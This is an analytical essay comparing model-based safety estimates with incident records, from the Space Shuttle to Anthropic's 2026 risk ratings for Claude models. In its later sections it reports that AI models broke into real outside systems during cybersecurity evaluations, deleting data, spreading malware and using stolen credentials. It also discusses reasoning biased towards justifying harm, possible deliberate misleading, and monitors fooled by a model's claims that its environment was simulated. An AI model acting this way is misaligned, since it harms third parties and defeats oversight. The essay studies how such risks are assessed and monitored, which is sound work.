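# Can model-based safety estimates for AI systems hide tail risk until failures are observed?

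## What a model-based estimate is, and what a clean record can show

Companies that build advanced AI systems rate the danger of each system before they release it. The outcomes that worry them most, such as a system helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, have not happened, so the companies have to use model-based estimates. These are risk figures or ratings that people derive from tests, assumptions and reasoning. Outcome-based estimates come from failures and near-failures in real use. Engineers and insurers have long used both kinds, and the two sometimes differ greatly. The Space Shuttle is a well-documented case.

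### Two numbers for the Space Shuttle

Before *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Their working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Shuttle flew until 2011. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA's Harry Jones counts 133 successful missions and two losses, *Challenger* and (in 2003) *Columbia*, or about one loss in 68 flights. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. But they are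 enough to reject the managers' estimate, because if it had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The managers had evidence from earlier rockets. The range safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He allowed that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle carried two boosters, so the rate per flight doubles. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Jones describes the same response to an earlier NASA risk study, which found a booster failure rate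 of about 1 in 40. NASA set the finding aside and, as an "engineering judgment", assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

NASA later re-estimated the risk of earlier Shuttle flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the agency's Shuttle risk model, which by then included the lessons of both accidents, to the vehicle as it was at the time of those flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) relays a Florida Today report that gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same analysis: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16.

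These figures are also model-based estimates rather than the true odds, and they fit the record a little awkwardly. At 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, NASA had only about a 7% chance of getting through the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss; at a constant 1 in 12, the chance is about 12%. Neither is absurdly low, but the engineers' 1 in 100 fits the early flights better. I think Hamlin's finding about the trend is more robust. Although 24 successes raised confidence in the Shuttle, the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after the accidents.

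The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a NASA director recalled the official risk estimate before the *Challenger* accident as 1 in 10,000, and that a study for NASA soon after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. In finance, this kind of change is called repricing, a fast, large revision of a price, rating or permission after new evidence about risk. Traders mark an asset to model when they value it by a calculation because no market price is available, and mark it to market when they use the price that buyers actually pay. NASA had in effect marked the Shuttle's safety to model. Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are rare but very severe. Exposure is how much is at stake if a failure occurs, counted in the uses, users, copies or contracts that it could affect.

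### Zero failures in n trials

Surgeons face a small version of the Shuttle managers' problem when a new operation has not yet gone badly wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a formula they can use, the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

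Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. Then all n trials pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives a clean run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Just before the *Challenger* disaster, n was 24. That is slightly too few for the approximation, but the exact equation gives about 12%, so the Shuttle's clean record ruled out only risks worse than about 1 in 8. Counting only losses also gave almost no evidence about whether the engineers or the managers were right, because a run of 24 safe flights has a 79% chance of happening if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 and is practically certain if it is 1 in 100,000.

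AI developers can run far more trials than NASA could, but their systems also get far more use. If a developer puts a model through 100,000 tests and sees no severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000 per use. Over a billion uses, that is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

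Wider use makes this worse even when the estimate is correct. Suppose a model fails severely once in ten million uses on average. Over the first million uses, the expected number of severe failures is 0.1, and the chance of seeing any is just under 10%. Over a billion uses, the expected number is 100, so the expected harm is a thousand times greater even though the risk per use is unchanged. The early period will most likely produce a clean record, which then looks like a reason to expand use. These expected numbers are also only averages. Copies that share a flaw can fail together, much as many mortgages defaulted together in 2007 and 2008.

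The rule holds only if the trials resemble the uses and somebody notices the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who meet a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. A further difficulty for AI is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness.

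An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes the rule's place in drug regulation, notes that it can overstate the frequency of some unobserved side effects. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper bounds, adopted out of caution, may backfire when people use them in later calculations and decisions. It proposes a Bayesian approach instead, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what one knew before the trials, and updates it on the result.

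That advice is sound, but in the AI example it produces an estimate that comes almost entirely from the prior, which was based on reasoning about the system. Someone whose prior is roughly equivalent to ten million earlier clean trials starts with an expected risk of about 1 in 10 million, and a further 100,000 clean tests lower that figure by about 1%. For risks well below 1/n, then, an estimate accompanied by many test results may still be mostly model-based.

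Counting near-failures helps more than counting only failures. The Space Shuttle flew 24 times before the *Challenger* accident without losing a vehicle, but *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing anomalies in the solid rocket boosters on 14 of those flights. A booster seal then failed on the 25th. The anomalies were precursors, lesser events that complete some of the steps towards a severe accident. NASA knew about them but drew the wrong conclusion. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber sealing ring to a third of its radius. Because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings were never meant to erode at all, so erosion was a sign of something nobody understood. He compared the argument from past success to Russian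 roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

If tests cannot reach very small probabilities, an argument has to, and arguments have a failure rate of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion has given P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), which is

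P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.99 in a million to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated risk, and nine tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. The paper gives a more extreme example, in which a calculated risk of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000.

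Ord and colleagues split soundness into three requirements: an adequate background theory (T), an adequate model of the case at hand (M) and correct calculations (C). The probability that an argument is sound is then P(A) = P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C). They also look for evidence of how often research and similar work contains errors. One statistical analysis suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as top journals are. Hospital studies imply dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these figures measure errors in risk reports, and most errors would not change a conclusion. Still, a 1% chance of a serious flaw does not seem too high, especially in a field as young as AI risk assessment.

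The other input, P(X|not A), is much harder to defend. Suppose the chance of a flaw stays at 1%. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in 100,000, the total hardly moves from one in a million. If it is 1 in 10, the total is about 1 in 1,000. Because the total varies by a factor of nearly a thousand depending on a number that is close to guesswork, the formula is better for checking overconfidence than for producing a new figure. That check would have helped NASA. A manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000, but gave the engineers a one-in-ten chance of being right about 1 in 100, should have quoted about 1 in 1,000.

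Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument raises the estimated risk when the calculated figure is already minute, because almost any alternative figure is higher. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that doubt could just as well lower the estimate. No argument is ever certain, but they point out that independent arguments can together support a low estimate. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, are both flawed only once in 10,000 cases, and the total in the worked example drops back to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, since two arguments by the same team, from the same tests, may well fail for the same reason.

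*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this philosophical point to how courts should treat the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A physicist had spoken of a probability below 10^−40 for a disaster there involving black holes. A court could safely ignore such a small probability if it were right, but the chance that the estimate is wrong is vastly larger, and a judge would need to weigh that chance.

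Rocketry gives a rough measure of how much risk models leave out. Benjamin and colleagues compared the total early risk of several launch vehicles with the risk from causes engineers already understood. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, about 3 for the American Atlas, and close to 1 for Delta, which inherited its design from an earlier rocket that had failed many times. They estimate that just before *Challenger*, the Shuttle's risk was about five times what a detailed model of the time would have given. These multiples are much smaller than the thousandfold correction in *Probing the Improbable*. That fits the formula, because the known risks of early rockets were several per cent, which left less room for an unknown term to dominate. An unknown term could more easily dominate a rating that rests on a calculated risk of one in a million.

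### From an evaluation to a rating

A developer that wants to rate an AI model's risk starts with evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do, usually before release. If the worry is that criminals will use the model to break into a power company's network, evaluators have it attack a set of practice systems and record how many it breaks into. The developer also needs a threat model, which describes who might attempt the harm, by what steps, and where the AI would make a difference. The developer then considers its safeguards: training that makes the model refuse, filters on dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on access. It may pay outsiders to try to get round them. From all of this, the developer judges the remaining risk and expresses it as a word such as "low" or, less often, as a number.

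Some invented figures show where such a judgement is fragile. Suppose 100 groups a year try, the safeguards stop all but 1 in 20, and 1 in 50 of those who get through succeed because of the model. That gives an expected 0.1 successful attacks a year. The capability evaluation provides evidence for the 1 in 50 and the safeguard tests for the 1 in 20, but the number of groups is a guess. If somebody publishes a trick that lets half the groups past the safeguards, the expected number rises to one a year with no change in any capability score.

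*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two linked tasks: building scenarios that run from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. It finds that public attempts at the second task mostly just measure what models can do. It describes capability scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". The scores don't account for how attackers behave or which targets they choose, and they aren't in units of harm. The paper also finds that the scenarios developers do publish tend to cover one kind of risk and only part of the causal chain. A rating such as "low" based on such incomplete work can look more like a measurement than it is.

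The capability scores have a weakness too, because they set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. When it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that amount of effort. Barnett and Thiergart's example, now two years old, is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a type of software flaw) in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies it with tools and organises its work. It exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

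Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that failed attempts do not give strong evidence that a capability is absent. That may be too strong in general. A 5% score means little after a weak attempt, but surely means more after months of skilled effort, with extra training aimed at the task. They acknowledge that for misuse, evaluators only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, which is possible in principle. But a model acting on its own could use abilities that no human evaluator had found. With independent trials, a statistician can use 3/n to say how fast the bound shrinks as the trials accumulate. In both of these cases, nobody has a comparable formula for how much effort is enough to show that an AI model cannot do something.

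Developers can respond by testing for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and by leaving a margin. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the abilities will reliably appear in that order, since one improvement could bring both at once. P(not A) is meant to cover this kind of flaw in an argument, but a developer's rating rarely includes an entry for it.

### Why a clean record is no automatic substitute

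Still, the record is not a better guide than the models. In 1985, the Shuttle's own flights were consistent with a failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1 in 8, a range too wide to help anyone decide whether to launch. The engineers' judgement was far more useful. So was one of the early risk analyses that Benjamin and colleagues list, which gave 1 in 35, although another gave between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The range safety officer counted actual outcomes, but he too had to make an assumption, that the Shuttle's boosters were enough like older rockets. NASA's managers were wrong to reject that assumption, but the record alone could not have settled the question.

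Models can also overestimate risk. Jones recounts that a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. Apollo landed astronauts on the Moon and lost nobody in space, though a fire on the launch pad had killed three. Jones believes that awareness of the danger led people to take extraordinary care, which prevented the predicted failure, but the analysis may simply have been bad. The outcome alone cannot show which explanation is right. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA replaced it with a qualitative method that ranked each possible failure by how bad its worst case would be, with little attempt to estimate how likely the whole vehicle was to fail. Jones traces the Shuttle's dangerous design to the decision to stop the numerical work.

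*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares *Challenger* with AI, responds to the complaint that AI risk lacks the objective probabilities that rocket engineers had. It argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgement. That seems right, but it leaves open whose judgement deserves trust. The natural way to find out is to run a backtest, which compares past predictions with what then happened. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the backtest has to use lesser events, and somebody must have written down beforehand what would count as a warning.

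## Anthropic's risk ratings and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to attempt a backtest of this kind. Since October 2025 it has rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment at least five times. It has also disclosed several failures relevant to those ratings, one of which happened before it gave its February 2026 rating. They test some of the premises behind the ratings, but they cannot show directly whether the ratings were right, because none of the failures was a catastrophe.

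### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating. It estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The full text (Anthropic, 2025) gives 20 August 2025 as the rough cut-off for the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the rating covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and, within stated limits, later models.

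Anthropic rated the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 twice in February 2026. The first rating was in a sabotage report that Anthropic had promised in the model's system card. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* dates the report's release to 11 February and gives the rating as "very low but not negligible". The first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all the company's models, came out the same month and used the same wording for sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so a break-in at one company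 would fall far short of the definition.

Anthropic published a separate risk update for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It published the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June (Anthropic, 2026). The card's summary first gave the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. On 14 August, the company published the second edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and raised the rating to "low". This edition focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

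It is hard to tell how large that revision was, because the February summary gives no numbers for its ratings and a drafting error in June moved the rating as far as the August reassessment did. In February Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat, but according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August version of the category leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. A narrower category should carry less risk, so the real increase may be somewhat bigger than the wording suggests.

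Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April it had determined that its exposure "was growing faster than our defenses". The exposure came partly from outsiders who might steal a model and partly from Anthropic's own autonomous agents, whose use had reached a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring could not handle. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In June it still rated alignment risk "very low".

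### The argument of August 2026

The August rating rests on eight numbered claims. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected total catastrophic harm that misaligned computations cause despite safeguards. It calls a form of misalignment known if the company has reason to think it exists, and unknown otherwise. It also calls misalignment pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only under narrow conditions, such as when a model is confident that nobody is testing it.

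Known misalignment goes into one group. Unknown misalignment, if it is severe enough to contribute to a catastrophe, goes into two, pervasive and context-dependent. For each group, let P be the probability that such misalignment occurs, H the expected harm if it does, and U the share of the harm that safeguards leave unmitigated. The risk is then

R = P·H·U (known) + P·H·U (unknown, pervasive) + P·H·U (unknown, context-dependent).

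As thezvi points out, this is an accounting identity. It is true by definition and contains no evidence, so the result depends entirely on the values put into it, which Anthropic gives in words rather than numbers.

| Misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if it occurs (H) | Share unmitigated (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Expected harm low (Claim 2) | Mitigation likely (Claim 5) |
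| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Mitigation somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | One claim for P and H together: expected harm low (Claim 4) | (Claim 4) | Mitigation likely (Claim 5) |

For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic makes no claim that limits the harm and only a weak claim about mitigation, so its risk assessment depends almost entirely on the probability. Anthropic offers four arguments that such misalignment is very unlikely, but each alone supports a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models supports "unlikely". Experiments in which the company deliberately trained models to be misaligned support "somewhat unlikely" for ordinary models, as do the training processes it used. The alignment tests support "unlikely".

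The four moderate arguments share a dependency, so they may not add up to a strong one. Ord and colleagues also make independence a condition for combining arguments. If a model could misbehave without leaving traces, its predecessors might have done so too, and both past experience and the alignment tests would look clean. Much therefore depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that they do badly in tests of whether they can reason without writing the reasoning down, leave things out of what they write, disguise their actions and choose the right moment to act. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. It also lists among the argument's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more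 common, than it believes. A model that was good at hiding things might also recognise these tests and do badly on purpose.

In support of Claim 5, Anthropic argues that a model would have to plan and try many times to do catastrophic damage, and that monitors would catch at least one of the attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 20 attempts and monitors have only a 20% chance of catching each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that monitors miss all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all the attempts take place somewhere nobody monitors, the chance of missing them all rises to about 11%, and better monitoring elsewhere would hardly reduce it.

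The formula covers only eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help future models or escaping with a copy of its own weights. Two claims address what the formula leaves out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Anthropic concludes, as quoted by thezvi, that the covered risk is "very low based on these claims", but then rates it "only low due to increased uncertainty". The company raised the rating to allow for the possibility that its argument was wrong, not because a value in the table had changed. Developers' ratings usually lack such an allowance. Including one seems an improvement on February, though nobody outside the company can tell how large it was or what would change it.

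Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 review the section before publication. The model had access to much of the company's internal discussion and finished in 24 minutes. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model attributed the increase in uncertainty to other developers' systems rather than Anthropic's. Anthropic thought this was overstated, because incidents with its own systems had contributed. The model also judged that the arguments might support an even lower rating, but that they would weaken as models became better at evading oversight. The review is not independent evidence, since a Claude model was assessing the risk from Claude models, but it did identify one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed, and Anthropic added caveats.

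thezvi notices something simpler. If the risk from engineered misalignment is already "low", a total that includes it cannot be "very low". On that reading, the August claims never supported "very low" for misalignment as a whole, with or without the extra caution.

### Four intrusions, one of them unread

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during what became known as the Hugging Face intrusion. This prompted Anthropic to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had broken into real systems.

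Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) gives a fuller account. In each case, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, as is normal in such evaluations.

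Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with a name similar to its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points and found that the model usually continued, so it may have stopped by luck.

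The Mythos 5 incident worries Anthropic most. The model published malicious software in a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but mostly acted the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

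Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. By September it thought this interpretation had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment in them: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its next step, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder examples of both in earlier system cards, but it concedes that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

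The three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four of them. Six in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 23,500. An evaluator who opened a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally used automated reviews of only a sample afterward.

An AI agent carried out the scan and overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR. They recorded a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, had asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could affirm that the first three incidents were the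 only ones.

An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January. When Anthropic rated the model's risk as "very low but not negligible" in its sabotage report of 11 February, the transcript of the attack was already in the company's records, but apparently nobody had read it. Anthropic discovered the intrusion six to eight months after it happened.

A clean record can therefore mean that no failures happened, or that nobody looked at the ones that did. The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers look at a fraction r of n runs and recognise a failure in a run they review with probability d, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n·r·d). If they review no runs, a clean record is no evidence about the failure rate. Suppose a developer has a million runs, reviews 1% of them and recognises half of the failures it reviews. If it finds none, it can exclude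 only failure rates above 6 in 10,000, so the million runs could still include up to 600 failures.

Unlike NASA, which had inspected its eroded seals, Anthropic did not read the January transcript in time. Doing so might have led it to find the open connections and prevent the other three intrusions, which came later in exercises built by the same outside partner. The wording of the risk rating would perhaps not have changed much. Anthropic does not consider the January incident, the fourth to be discovered, more severe than the others, and it moved the rating by only one step after learning of the first three.

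Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as bad or worse. That is somewhat reassuring, but finding four out of four is statistically compatible with a scan that catches only about 47% of such cases, and Anthropic knew about these four before it designed the scan. A scan that catches half of such cases would have only about a 6% chance of missing all of the remaining intrusions if there were four, but a 50% chance if there were one.

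### Biological filters that were off for eleven months

After the February report, Anthropic also discovered a fault in its safeguards. Since May 2025 it had used automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on exchanges with the contractors who rate the models' answers, about 133 million in total. Clubic explains that a setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of alerts that would have revealed the fault.

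About 50,000 contractors had access. Outside firms had recruited and vetted them, and many of these firms could not have stopped even an unsophisticated bad actor from getting in. In February, Anthropic had listed real-time filters and manual vetting of users exempt from them among its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. Neither protection was working as described for these contractors.

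Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, about 9 in a million. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Reviewers read the 62, plus a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly malicious use, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. The gap therefore appears to have done no harm, although this depends on how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed.

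Anthropic still revised the rating. In February it was "very low but not negligible" for known types of weapons. According to Clubic, the August rating for chemical and biological weapons was low but not negligible. Anthropic had already rated the risk for novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty, in February.

Anthropic raised its current rating because of a fault that had ended in April. Its reason is that one such gap makes others more likely, including some it does not know about. This seems right. The February rating wrongly assumed that the filters covered the relevant traffic. Nobody had been hurt, so a company that waited for harm before revising its rating would have learned nothing from the error.

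Clubic describes a second lapse, from April 2026, in which contractors at a data-labelling firm used a flaw to get unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. They had access for several weeks, until Anthropic heard about it from outside and closed it within 90 minutes. Outsiders also contributed to other discoveries. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the scan of the 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth intrusion was found because METR needed records.

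### Would monitoring catch something worse?

Critics argue that these unnoticed failures undermine the August rating, because the claims about mitigation assume that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. thezvi complains that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 runs with unintended internet access, including three that hacked real systems, until events at OpenAI led it to check. The 141,006 figure overstates the case, since Anthropic describes these as runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the six runs in which models attacked real systems are enough to support the objection.

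Anthropic replies that the actions were narrow in scope. It says the models kept trying to solve the exercise, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done, and that in some cases they tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and says released models have safeguards that these lacked. It also makes the fair point that its rating is about catastrophic risk.

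Both sides have a point because they address different factors in the formula. Anthropic's reply is mostly about harm. The intrusions look like known misalignment in pursuit of a task, and they did limited damage, as one would expect from Claim 2. The critics address the share that safeguards leave unmitigated. The incidents count against the company on that factor, and its reply about scope does not explain why it took months to find them.

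A better defence is that attacks are unusually hard to notice in cybersecurity evaluations. The model is supposed to be hacking something, so a transcript full of hacking looks normal, whereas the same actions would stand out in everyday coding work. Claim 5 also deals mainly with Anthropic's internal use of its models, while these intrusions happened in a partner's test environment. But the argument at least partly covered evaluations, since both the April update and the August report contain a section on monitoring during training and evaluations. Anthropic later conceded that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. This kind of gap undermines the calculation with 20 attempts, because a model can make any number of attempts in a place that isn't monitored.

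Anthropic has since tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and new real-time monitors catch the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated as true and so found nothing real at stake.

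That failure matters for Claim 1 because the tests behind the claim measure whether a model can deceive its overseers on purpose. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to, but its biased reasoning had much the same effect. Anthropic also found evidence, which it treats as weak, that the model may have been misleading on purpose. The model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and studies of its internal activity weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Either way, a model's poor performance in tests of deliberate concealment does not show that a monitor will understand what it reads.

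The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The model was again running without cyber safeguards, but Anthropic says that this time it had internet access by design. A mistaken connection therefore cannot explain its actions. As of 9 September, Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts.

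This weakens the view that Anthropic's own incidents were mainly caused by misconfiguration. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they went on attacking them. According to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose account appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has conceded that the company could have handled it better.

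The evidence about causes is also mixed. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, contributed. In April it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as these. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and tried to evade its monitoring, and it misbehaved more than the production models did. So defects that occur in real training can produce broadly dangerous behaviour, which makes the probability in Claim 3 harder to dismiss. But the behaviour was easy to see once somebody tested for it, as Anthropic's argument predicts.

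In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

### What could refute "very low"?

A catastrophe would be strong evidence against the rating, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Years without one would support the rating only weakly, just as the Shuttle's 24 safe flights only weakly supported the managers' figure. Because "very low" has no number attached, nobody can calculate how likely that many years without a catastrophe would be if the rating were right.

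The separate claims are easier to test because their consequences show up sooner. Claim 5 implies that monitors catch most serious attempts, so Anthropic can plant attempts in the places where its models work and count how many the monitors miss. Planted attempts have to include settings that the monitoring team did not choose, or the test will have the same gaps as the monitors. The delay before discovery is another useful measure. Anthropic could commit to raising the rating if anyone inside or outside the company finds a serious incident that has been in its records for more than, say, 30 days. The January intrusion would have met that condition several times over.

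An incident that fits none of the eight pathways would count against Claim 7. The 2026 intrusions are arguably such incidents, since breaking into an unrelated company to finish an exercise does not obviously fit any of the eight. Anthropic could reply that the pathways are meant to cover catastrophes and that these events were too small to count, but that reasoning would also rule out almost any precursor to a catastrophe as counterevidence. thezvi raises a related objection that showing the eight listed dangers are under control is weak evidence about unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defences with the list in mind.

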